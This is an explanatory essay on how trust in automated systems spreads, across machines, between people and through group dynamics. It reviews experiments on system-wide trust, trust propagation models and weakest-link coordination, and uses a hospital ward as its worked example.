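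Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, then tested whether false alarms or misses by one aid do more to lower trust in the others. Participants monitored eight gauges, each with its own aid. The first aid was right 70 percent of the time and made either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were always right. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect. False alarms made people less ready to act on another aid's warning and less willing to do nothing when it was silent. If the same is true on the ward, false alarms at bed 4 would make a nurse slower to answer the alarm at bed 5 and lead her to spend time checking patients whose monitors are quiet.

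*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes two later attempts to help people tell the machines apart. In 2016, Walliser and colleagues gave participants feedback on the performance of every component. People no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. In the formula above, feedback reduced w, but not to 0. In 2018, Kluck and colleagues had people work with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. People still trusted the four as a single system, perhaps because they were all drones.

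The effect also appeared under a heavier workload in Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants supervised two drones and a collision avoidance aid at the same time. When one drone had low reliability, they trusted and used the other, perfectly reliable drone less.

### Airline passengers

Participants in the earlier experiments had seen the reliable machines work. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid instead used an online survey that asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Respondents then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen. They trusted all five less than did people who read about a flight without the fault. In most cases, trust in the other devices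 fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

That is a very large spillover, but these passengers knew nothing else about the aircraft. A nurse who has watched the triage program for a year can weigh its record against a failure elsewhere. The passengers were also rating an imagined flight, so distrusting the landing gear had no consequences for them.

### A smart home

Lopez and colleagues tested system-wide trust in a much less dangerous setting. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice. For the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. For the next 48, it worked 60 percent of the time in the living room and still worked perfectly in the other rooms. The students rated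 their trust in each room's automation, from 0 to 100, at the end of each stage.

| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

In the four-voice group, trust fell only in the living room, where the fault occurred, as component-specific trust predicts. In the single-voice group, trust changed in all four rooms when one was faulty, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three reliable rooms rose, and the system-wide hypothesis predicts that it should fall. Neither group showed a drop in trust in the reliable rooms.

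Trust in the reliable rooms may have risen because their lights compared well with the living room's, or because the students had seen them work for 48 more trials. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group whose lights all kept working. Neither explains why trust rose only with one voice.

The students' behaviour is weaker evidence that separate voices help. They used the living room's automation less once it became faulty, and the number of voices did not significantly affect how their use changed from room to room. So giving every monitor on the ward its own voice might change what nurses say about the monitors without changing how they use them.

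Lopez and colleagues also suggest why their results differ from those of the gauge experiments. Their students had no time pressure and could easily set the lights by hand. Someone watching several gauges while steering a drone may not have enough attention left to remember which aid was wrong.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

Workload can't be the whole explanation, because fighter pilots in a demanding simulation didn't show the effect either. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes this experiment, led by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Thirteen experienced pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator supervised four uncrewed aircraft through six scenarios. In four scenarios, one aircraft made an error. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to attack a ground target.

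A faulty aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. Giving the aircraft different names and capabilities had no significant effect, though there was little loss of trust in the other three to prevent.

The experiment had only thirteen pilots, so its estimate of the average change in trust is imprecise. Suppose the change in a pilot's trust in the reliable aircraft after a fault elsewhere has a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale. The 95 percent margin of error on the average change is then about 0.6 points. If the observed average were zero, the true effect could still be a fall of half a point. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that these pilots react as strongly as the imaginary airline passengers did, but it can't rule out a modest fall in trust. Lyons stresses that the sample was small and that other researchers need to replicate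 the result.

If the difference from the gauge experiments is real, expertise is one possible explanation. Lopez and colleagues point out that most studies use students who spend less than an hour with the system, and that the only three studies to run over several days are among the few that found component-specific trust. Two of those three are by Lee and Moray. This suggests that time spent with particular machines matters, perhaps more than professional skill. The pilots had long careers but had worked with these aircraft in only six scenarios.

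Feedback is another possible explanation. According to slides by team members Mator and Piper, pilots in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* heard over the headset about any error they hadn't reported within 20 seconds, so every pilot knew that something had gone wrong. But Geels and colleagues also gave feedback and still found system-wide trust, so feedback alone is unlikely to explain the result.

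Realism could matter too, but the simulation also differed from the gauge experiments in other ways. The faulty aircraft lagged behind its formation for a while and then corrected itself, which is a mild error that a pilot can trace to one aircraft. An aid that is wrong 30 percent of the time performs much worse. Finding out which of these differences matters would require testing students in the pilots' simulator or pilots on the gauge task.

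### When is it reasonable to generalise?

Researchers usually treat system-wide trust as a mistake. It was one in most of these experiments because the experimenters had made the aids independent of each other, but real machines often aren't independent.

Suppose the vendor has just installed a software update on every monitor, and the nurse thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the update is defective. If it is, 40 percent of each monitor's readings will be wrong, and otherwise 5 percent will be. Before seeing any readings, she should expect a given reading to be wrong with probability

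$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.12$$

How far she should generalise from one monitor's error depends on what caused it. If the first reading at bed 4 turns out to be wrong, the chance that the update is defective rises to 0.08/0.12, or 67 percent. She should then expect the monitor at bed 5 to be right 72 percent of the time, down from 88 percent, although it has made no errors. If she later finds that the finger sensor at bed 4 had come loose, the error is not evidence about the update, and her trust in the monitor at bed 5 should return to 88 percent.

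A shared maker is usually a weaker reason to distrust a second machine than shared software. A false alarm from a monitor suggests that the company tests its products badly, which is some reason to doubt its infusion pumps, but the pumps may come from a better team. When machines share data, a fault in one can cause errors in another. If the triage program ranks patients using blood oxygen readings from the monitor at bed 4, a faulty monitor will make the ranking wrong even if the program has no defect.

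In some systems it makes sense to judge all the parts together. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works, and whose operator should perhaps stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable. Robot swarms are another example, since each member adjusts its behaviour to its nearest neighbours. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, people intended to rely less on a swarm when more of its members were degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarm found. This may be sensible because a swarm with damaged members, even if it still finds its targets, has fewer working members to fall back on if more fail.

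Winter and colleagues describe the devices on the aircraft as logically independent, and they do work independently. But the same airline maintains them all, and masks that fall by mistake are some evidence of careless maintenance. That evidence can justify part of the passengers' loss of trust. It can hardly justify losing nearly as much trust in the landing gear as in the masks, because that would require almost every cause of a mask fault to affect the landing gear too.

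### From one algorithm to all of them

If people think of AI as one kind of thing, a scandal in one agency could damage trust in unconnected systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

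| Study | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, nationally representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate stated | 5.44 | 4.77 |

People expected failure from the second algorithm more than from the second person. The gap was about half a point in the first three studies, and it also appeared among people who worked in technology. In the fourth study, people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

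Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as more alike than humans. In the fourth study, participants did rate algorithms as more similar to each other (5.60 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 for people), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap.

These studies compared algorithms with people after a failure, but had no comparison group that read about no failure. If people simply expected algorithms to be worse at calculating benefits, the same gap would appear without anyone generalising from the failure. Telling everyone the usual error rate, as the fourth study did, only partly addresses this problem. Better evidence comes from another study, where the gap disappeared when participants read that the algorithms, or the people, doing this work had little in common. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have remained.

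Longoni and colleagues note that US agencies either build their own algorithms or buy them from various contractors, so the algorithms in two states are unlikely to be similar. But a resident of Kentucky can't easily find out who built her state's system. If two states did buy the same program, it would repeat the same error in both, whereas two human officials would rarely share one. Some extra caution about algorithms is therefore reasonable until people know who built them.

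Other studies have also found that distrust can spread from one AI system to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes two of them. In a study by Richardson and colleagues, people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one performed poorly. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, participants watched an AI or a human behave harmfully, and distrust of the AI spread to AI systems in general more than distrust of the human spread to people in general.

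Distrust may not pass so easily from a person to a machine. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people evaluated a technician who worked with an AI aid. When the technician failed, people trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change detectably. A doctor on a ward might likewise get the blame for a bad decision that the triage program had encouraged.

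### One language model, many tasks

It is harder to say what counts as a component when the machine is a language model, because the same program can correct a letter, plan a holiday and explain a blood test, and may be much better at one of these than another. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, and its accuracy differed for each task. Participants who finished one task rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than others did began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. This could be partly because optimistic people give high estimates for everything.

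Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each task. That seems too strict. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, good performance on grammar is some evidence of good performance on travel. A user generalizes too much only if she assumes a stronger correlation between tasks than really exists, and she is unlikely to know how strong it is.

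People may also judge an AI by the wrong tasks. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy. For example, a user who has seen a model miscount the letters in a word may never ask it to summarise a contract.

Outside experiments, many users don't seem to generalise much. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said that a language model making things up had not changed their trust in such models, 20 percent reported a small loss of trust and 31 percent a significant one. Some participants trusted a model for certain questions but not for important ones, or not on subjects they knew nothing about, which is close to component-specific trust. Others had not known that models make things up until the survey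 gave them an example. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Participants reported their own changes in trust, and people who had stopped using AI altogether may not have taken part.

### When the one who trusts is a machine

AI agents now work in teams, so they too have to decide how much to check each other. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a survival game for four agents. To escape, one agent has to volunteer a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle and can pay a coin to check another. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents ran the same language model, and a script controlled the fourth so that Chen could decide when it failed. Chen takes it as a sign of trust when the model checks less often than a version of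 it with no memory of earlier games. This measures behaviour and doesn't require the model to have any attitude.

Chen reports that after one early failure by the scripted agent, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on that agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread theirs over the whole team. This looks like component-specific trust in the first two models and system-wide trust in the other two. Chen bases this classification on the share of checks aimed at the agent that failed. The division is less clear in rough counts of checks per target, calculated by multiplying that share by the total number of checks.

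| Model | Checks per game on the scripted agent: never failed → failed once | Checks per game on the others: never failed → failed once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.6 |

With Gemini, the failure added more checks on the agents that had not failed than on the one that had. With Sonnet, checking hardly changed. These figures come from only five runs in which the scripted agent never failed and ten in which it failed once, so small differences mean little.

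Checking everyone may be reasonable in this game, because the agents never see who gave a wrong answer and have to work it out from conflicting endorsements or the death of a volunteer. A nurse who knows that a patient got the wrong treatment, but not whether the monitor, the triage program or a colleague was at fault, also has reason to check all three. When the scripted agent failed in two consecutive games, the evidence against it was clearer, and Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at that agent, compared with 25 percent after a single failure. When the two failures were far apart, the share was 24 percent, about the same as after a single failure.

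## How does trust in a machine pass from one person to another?

A person gains direct experience of a machine by using it, and indirect experience from other people's reports. Few F-16 pilots have needed their collision avoidance system to save them, so most judge it partly by what happened on other people's flights. A nurse who is new to a ward likewise hears from her colleagues that the triage program is excellent, or that it is hopeless, before she has used it.

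### How much is a colleague's opinion worth?

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, extended the Beta model of direct experience to include other people's reports. They call the result the trust inference and propagation model. The nurse's trust in a machine is still a/(a + b), but now a colleague's opinion can change a or b as well. If the colleague trusts the machine more than she does, a increases. If the colleague trusts it less, b increases:

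$$a \to a + g\,c\,(u - t) \quad \text{if } u > t$$

$$b \to b + h\,c\,(t - u) \quad \text{if } u < t$$

Here t is the nurse's own trust in the machine, u is the trust her colleague reports, and c is her trust in the colleague, all between 0 and 1. The gains g and h describe how strongly she reacts to good and bad reports in general. A report therefore has more effect the further it is from her own view and the more she trusts the colleague.

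Suppose both gains are 5. The first nurse in the table has a = b = 5, so her trust is 0.5. A colleague she trusts at 0.8 reports a trust of 0.9, which raises her a by 5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.6. If s is 1, each success she sees for herself adds 1 to a, so the colleague's report has the same effect on a as 1.6 successes.

| a and b before | Trust in the colleague | Colleague's report | Trust before | Trust after |
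|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.569 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.519 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.431 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.508 |

The nurse in the last row has ten times as much experience, and the report barely changes her trust in the machine. So in this model, colleagues' opinions matter most to newcomers.

The model treats every report as new, even when the colleague is repeating herself. If the colleague reports 0.9 ten times, the first nurse's trust climbs to 0.75, although she learned nothing after the first report. Low trust in the colleague slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Four reports from the colleague she trusts at 0.2 raise her trust to 0.565, almost as much as one report from the colleague she trusts at 0.8. Guo and colleagues prove that a person who never uses the machine, and only hears from someone who does, eventually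 reaches the same trust as that person. The proof holds her trust in the other person constant, which is probably unrealistic, because a nurse who keeps hearing praise from a colleague she doubts may come to doubt the colleague more.

If both people use the machine, their opinions of it move closer together but don't necessarily meet. Suppose two nurses use a program that is right 80 percent of the time. One weighs successes and failures equally, and the other counts each failure four times. On their own, their trust in the program would settle at 0.80 and 0.50. If they take turns with it and report to each other after every use, with the same gains as before and mutual trust of 0.8, their trust in the program settles at about 0.63 and 0.57. Talking improves the second nurse's calibration but worsens the first nurse's, because without it her trust would have matched the program's reliability.

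### Fifteen pairs and two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who looked for threats in simulated drone images. One drone was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, the researchers randomly assigned one drone to each partner. After the session, each person rated their trust in the drone they had used. The computer then showed them their partner's rating of the other drone, and they updated their own rating of that drone. Partners shared only their ratings, and neither saw how the other's drone had scored.

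The pairs' average trust in the better drone rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and their trust in the worse one fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The Beta model gives similar final values, 0.82 and 0.43, when failures count double. Guo and colleagues report that the full model had a significantly smaller average error than a version that left out the other person's ratings.

That improvement is weaker evidence for the full model than it seems. The version without indirect experience cannot change a person's trust in a drone while she is using the other one, which was about half the time, even though the screen had just shown her a teammate's rating and asked her to update her own in response. Almost any rule that moved her rating towards her teammate's would have done better than that version. The full model also had six adjustable numbers for each person and drone instead of four, which makes it easier to fit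 the data. A stricter test would compare the formula with one that gives every teammate the same weight, to show whether trust in the teammate matters as the model assumes.

Guo and colleagues also compared the differences between teammates' ratings with the differences between ratings from people on different teams. Everyone had used the same kinds of drones, but only teammates had exchanged ratings. The researchers report that this comparison, which doesn't depend on the formula being right, also shows an effect of indirect experience.

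### Do people listen more to those they trust?

The journal version of the paper, *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2024), also describes an experiment with 15 pairs. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) describes an experiment that bears more directly on the formula. In it, 64 people worked in pairs of friends or strangers, again for 15 sessions with two drones of different reliability. Trust in the drones passed from one person to the other in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other considerably more than strangers did, but trust in the drones did not pass between friends significantly more strongly.

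This fits poorly with the model, in which a higher c should make every report count for more. With only 32 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But there may also be no difference, plausibly because people can trust a friend to be loyal without thinking her a good judge of drones. Guo and colleagues had asked their participants to rate each other on how accurately they rated the drones, which is closer to what the formula requires. If the distinction holds outside the laboratory, a hospital that wants nurses to give a new program a fair trial should ask someone whose judgement of equipment they respect to introduce it, even if she isn't the most popular person on the ward.

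The model also assumes that people report their trust honestly. Participants in the 2023 experiment had a reason to, because a bonus of up to $10 depended on their pair's average accuracy. But a nurse who wants the hospital to replace a monitor has a reason to exaggerate its faults, and the manager who bought it has a reason to play them down.

Another assumption is that one number is enough to describe trust. Guo and colleagues argue that single numbers have predicted trust well in earlier models, and that reporting several would burden people. That is fair for an experiment that collects a rating after every session. But suppose a triage program is excellent for heart patients and poor for patients with infections. A nurse who has noticed this and reports 0.7 tells her colleague roughly how much to trust the program but not when, so she passes on her calibration without her resolution.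 The advice "Check it when there's an infection" would be much more useful, but the formula can't represent it.

### The opinions of strangers

Strangers' opinions also affect how much people trust a machine. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 participants, representative of American adults, read answers to nine search questions. Some participants saw AI-generated answers with a figure for how many users had found each one helpful. The researchers drew the figure at random from either a high range (65 to 95 percent) or a low one (5 to 35 percent). Participants trusted answers with low figures less than those with high ones, and were less willing to share them with a friend.

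The figures were random, so they were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Participants couldn't know this, and on a real website it is often sensible to consider other users' ratings. The experiment shows how easily whoever controls such a figure can change people's trust without changing the machine. The figures affected trust in the answers to seven of the nine questions, but not those on immigration and healthcare. Firm prior opinions may not explain these two exceptions, because the figures did affect trust in answers about gun control, on which people often have firm opinions too.

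The lower willingness to share could also make an unfair early rating last. If the first few users dislike an answer for a bad reason, fewer people pass it on, so fewer people who might have rated it higher see it. Li and Aral did not test this, and their participants only said what they would share.

People rarely mention other people's opinions when researchers ask what shapes their trust. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) reports interviews about an AI tool for analysing social media. One participant's trust had increased when someone they trusted recommended the tool, and two wanted experts or people they trusted to verify its output. All the experienced users talked about its accuracy and reliability and their own familiarity with it, and eight of the nine novices wanted explanations. Other people's opinions may matter less for a professional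 tool, but people may also fail to notice their influence, since few readers would name a percentage in the corner of the screen as their reason for believing an answer.

### One incident, three complaints

A nurse who hears several colleagues make the same complaint gives it more weight, and she should if each of them has seen the problem happen. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the triage program is defective, and that a colleague is three times as likely to complain about it if it is defective than if it is not. One complaint raises the chance to 43 percent, and three independent complaints raise it to 87 percent. But if all three colleagues are talking about the same patient, whom the program ranked last, they have given her only one piece of evidence, and the chance should still be 43 percent.

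She can find out by asking each of them whether they saw it themselves. The propagation model has no information about where an opinion came from, so it would count all three.

The opposite error occurs when a report passes along a chain. Suppose a night nurse has watched a monitor miss an emergency and now trusts it at 0.1. She tells a colleague, who tells another, who tells a third. Each listener starts at a = b = 5, trusts the person who told her at 0.8, and has a gain of 5.

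| Person | Trust in the monitor after hearing the report |
|---|---|
| Night nurse, who saw the failure | 0.10 |
| First listener | 0.431 |
| Second listener | 0.487 |
| Third listener | 0.497 |

By the third conversation, the warning has almost disappeared, even though everyone was honest. Each person passes on her own level of trust, which combines what she heard with what she already thought, so the next listener hears a milder version. Praise fades in the same way. Fading does no harm if the first person's opinion was baseless, but here the first person was the only one with any evidence.

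Both errors can happen on one ward in the same week. The night staff hear about one incident from three people and become alarmed, while the weekend staff, who are three conversations removed from the incident, hear nothing that would make them check the monitor.

Online marketplaces have a similar problem, because buyers have to judge sellers they have never dealt with. They use reputation systems, which collect the experiences of many buyers. Guo and colleagues distinguish centralised systems, which store one public score for each seller, from decentralised ones, in which each buyer keeps private scores that others can ask for. One decentralised system, FIRE, uses "witness reputation", which lets an agent with no experience of its own draw on the experience of others.

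The simplest equivalent for a ward is a shared log in which nurses record what each machine did, with the time and the bed. If three people reported Tuesday's ranking, the log would show one entry instead of three opinions, and night and weekend staff would read the same entry. The log also has to include how often each machine was right, because ten errors in 50 rankings suggest a bad program, while ten in 5,000 suggest a very good one. People could still exaggerate, but a false claim about a particular patient is easier to check than a low rating.

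### What happens when one person never changes her mind?

So far each nurse has listened to one colleague at a time. Some researchers describe a whole group's trust by averaging that of its members. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, which presents a model for assigning tasks in teams of people and robots. They ran the model only with simulated people. A plain average gives equal weight to someone who has never worked with a robot and someone who uses it every day. It also leaves out how the members influence each other.

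The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of that influence in 1974. In each round of discussion, everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions, including her own:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

The weight w<sub>ij</sub> is how much person i relies on person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

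Suppose two nurses trust the triage program at 0.8 and a doctor trusts it at 0.2, and each person repeatedly updates her trust to a weighted average of all three opinions. Each nurse gives her own opinion a weight of 0.6, the other nurse's 0.3 and the doctor's 0.1. If the doctor gives her own opinion 0.6 and each nurse's 0.2, all three soon agree on 0.68, fairly close to where the nurses began. If the doctor instead gives her own opinion a weight of 1, she never updates it, and the nurses' trust eventually falls to 0.2.

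| Rounds of discussion | Nurses' trust if the doctor averages too | Nurses' trust if the doctor never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

If nurses keep averaging their opinions of a machine with a doctor's, and she never changes hers, they end up sharing her opinion, whether or not she is right. The same happens in a group of any size if everyone else averages and the doctor's opinion reaches each of them, directly or through others. If two people who disagree never change their opinions, the others' opinions settle somewhere between theirs.

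The doctor in this example gives her colleagues' opinions no weight, but someone who does that need not be sceptical about the machine. An enthusiast who trusted the program at 0.95 and listened to nobody would pull the nurses up to 0.95, and the ward would over-trust the program instead of under-trusting it.

The doctor in this example is the least trusted participant, meaning that the others give her opinion the least weight, but the nurses end up agreeing with her because she never changes her opinion. Their low trust in her affects only how long this takes. If they gave her opinion a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, they would take 69 rounds instead of 7 to move halfway to it, but they would still reach it eventually. A third nurse whom the others trusted just as little, but who averaged opinions like the other nurses, would hardly affect the result. DeGroot's model therefore doesn't support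 the idea that the least trusted participant decides what the group thinks.

The doctor brings the nurses all the way to her own level of trust only because the weights are fixed. People who notice that a colleague never changes her mind may stop listening to her. If the nurses halved the weight they gave her after every round, their trust would fall only to about 0.69.

This result also depends on the nurses learning nothing new, because people in DeGroot's model only exchange opinions. Suppose the program is right 90 percent of the time, and each nurse moves 0.1 of the weight on her own opinion to the record she sees of the program's performance. If the doctor's weight is back at a constant 0.1, the nurses settle at 0.55, halfway between the doctor's opinion and the program's record. If they gave the record a weight of 0.3, they would settle at about 0.73. The doctor therefore has the most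 influence over trust in machines whose results her colleagues never see.

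## When could the least trusted participant decide the outcome?

Even if the nurses on a ward all share one opinion of the triage program, how well the ward works also depends on how its people and machines combine their work. If the ward needs every participant to do its part, one that does so much less often than the others will often spoil the result, but if any one participant is enough, that participant's failures may go unnoticed. The least trusted participant may therefore decide the outcome in one institution but not in another.

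This section starts with the least reliable participant, rather than the least trusted, because the rules for combining work apply to what participants do. Distrust affects the outcome by changing what the other participants do.

### Five rules for combining contributions

Economists traditionally assumed that a group's result is the sum of its members' contributions. A shared log of machine errors works roughly this way, since each entry adds to the total, whoever writes it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the lowest contribution, which tends to happen when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. A ward that isolates an infectious patient is about as safe as its most careless staff member makes it. Under the best-shot rule, the result equals the highest contribution. If several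 laboratories look for the same vaccine, one success is enough for everybody.

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) analysed work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product, so he multiplied the qualities of the steps together. He named the theory after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Giving a drug in hospital is similar. A doctor prescribes it, a program calculates the dose, a pharmacist dispenses it, a nurse sets the pump, and the pump delivers it. The fifth rule is the majority vote, as in a court with five judges.

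Suppose four of five participants do their part with probability 0.95 and the fifth with probability 0.6. In the table, these numbers are shares of full quality for the weakest-link and sum rules, and chances of success for the majority and best-shot rules. Kremer's model allows either meaning, and the product is the same.

| Rule | Weak participant at 0.6 | Weak participant raised to 0.95 | Weak participant at 0.6, others perfect |
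|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| Product (all needed) | 0.489 | 0.774 | 0.600 |
| Sum, as a share of the maximum | 0.880 | 0.950 | 0.920 |
| Majority of five | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Best single contribution | 0.999998 | 0.9999997 | 1.000 |

Under the first two rules, the other four participants cannot raise the result above 0.6. Under the majority rule, bringing the weak participant up to the others' standard adds less than 0.005. Its vote matters only when the other four split two against two, which happens in 1.4 percent of cases. Even if the weak participant were always wrong, the majority would be right 98.6 percent of the time. This assumes that participants make mistakes independently. A panel whose members all copy the same program has much less protection.

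Under the product rule, however, every participant's reliability affects the outcome, not just that of the weakest. Ten participants at 0.95 reduce the chance of success about as much as one at 0.6. A process with twenty steps at 0.95 succeeds only 36 percent of the time, even though all the steps are equally reliable.

The value of fixing the weak participant also depends on the rest of the group. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.95 adds 0.285 when the other four are at 0.95, but only 0.084 when they are at 0.7. A hospital therefore gains more from replacing one bad program when its other participants are strong.

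Giving one of a person's tasks to a less reliable machine can improve the overall result. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks and can spend more time on the others when a machine takes one over. Suppose a nurse does three tasks, each with a quality of 0.8, and the overall quality is their product, 0.512. A machine takes over one task and does it at only 0.75, but the nurse now has time to do the other two at 0.95. The product rises to 0.677, so removing the machine would make the result worse, even though it is the least reliable participant.

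### One arrangement can follow two rules

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared three ways for an organisation to decide on projects. A hierarchy requires every member's approval, a polyarchy requires only one member's, and a committee can require any number in between. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

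The kind of error a participant makes can therefore matter as much as how often it makes one. Suppose any of five people and machines on a ward can call the emergency team. In a real emergency, one call is enough, so one inattentive participant does little harm. On a quiet night, all five have to stay silent to avoid a false alarm. If four of them each make a false call on 1 percent of quiet nights and the fifth does so on 40 percent, the team is called needlessly on 42 percent of quiet nights. The arrangement follows the best-shot rule for catching emergencies and the product rule for avoiding false alarms.

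Requiring two calls would prevent most false alarms, but the ward would miss any emergency that only one participant noticed. To choose between requiring one call and requiring two, a hospital has to know whether the participant it distrusts tends to call too often or too rarely.

### How belief alone can decide

Suppose ten wards share a program that plans where to send new patients. Each ward has to keep its count of free beds up to date, and the plan is only as good as the least careful ward's count. Updating takes time that nurses would rather spend on patients.

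This resembles the minimum-effort game, which economists use to study coordination. In the version that Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) used in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ten players each choose an effort e from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the group's lowest effort minus their own:

$$\text{payoff}_i = 2\min(e_1,\dots,e_{10}) - e_i$$

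If every ward chooses 10, each gets 10. If one ward chooses 0, it gets 0 and the nine others get −10. If all choose 0, each gets 0.

Suppose a ward manager expects each of the other nine wards to choose either 10 or 0, and thinks there is a probability p that all nine will choose 10. If she chooses 10, she gets 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, or 20p − 10 on average. If she chooses 0, she gets 0. High effort is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least 0.5. The same threshold applies to choosing 5, which halves both the possible gain and the possible loss.

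If she judges the wards independently, p is the product of her trust in each of the nine. If she trusts eight of them at 0.99 each, their product is 0.923, so for p to reach 0.5 she needs to trust the ninth at 0.5/0.923, or about 0.54.

| Trust in each of eight wards | Trust needed in the ninth |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | No level is enough |

The least trusted ward can decide the outcome only if she trusts the others highly. In the last row, she would choose 0 even if she were certain of the ninth ward, because her small doubts about the other eight add up.

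The calculation doesn't include how reliable the ninth ward really is. Suppose the ward would update its figures every hour, but all the other managers trust it at only 0.5. Then p is 0.46, and high effort would lower each one's payoff by an average of 0.77. If they care only about their own payoffs, they choose 0. The ninth ward now gets nothing for its effort, so it stops too, and everyone who doubted it appears to have been right. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) make the same point about weakest-link games, where merely believing that someone else will invest the minimum justifies doing so oneself.

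Even a manager who trusts the ninth ward completely should choose 0 if she thinks the other managers don't, because she should then expect them to choose 0.

If a program took the ninth ward's place and sent the bed figures automatically, it would keep sending them after the other wards stopped, so the managers could eventually discover that it was reliable. But they would have to see each ward's figures separately. Once the other wards have stopped, the lowest effort is 0 whether the program does everything or nothing, so the managers can't judge it from the finished plan.

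The threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs. Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, use a general version in which each unit of the group's lowest effort is worth a and each unit of one's own effort costs c. Raising one's effort by a unit costs c for certain and earns a with probability p, so it pays only if

$$p \ge \frac{c}{a}$$

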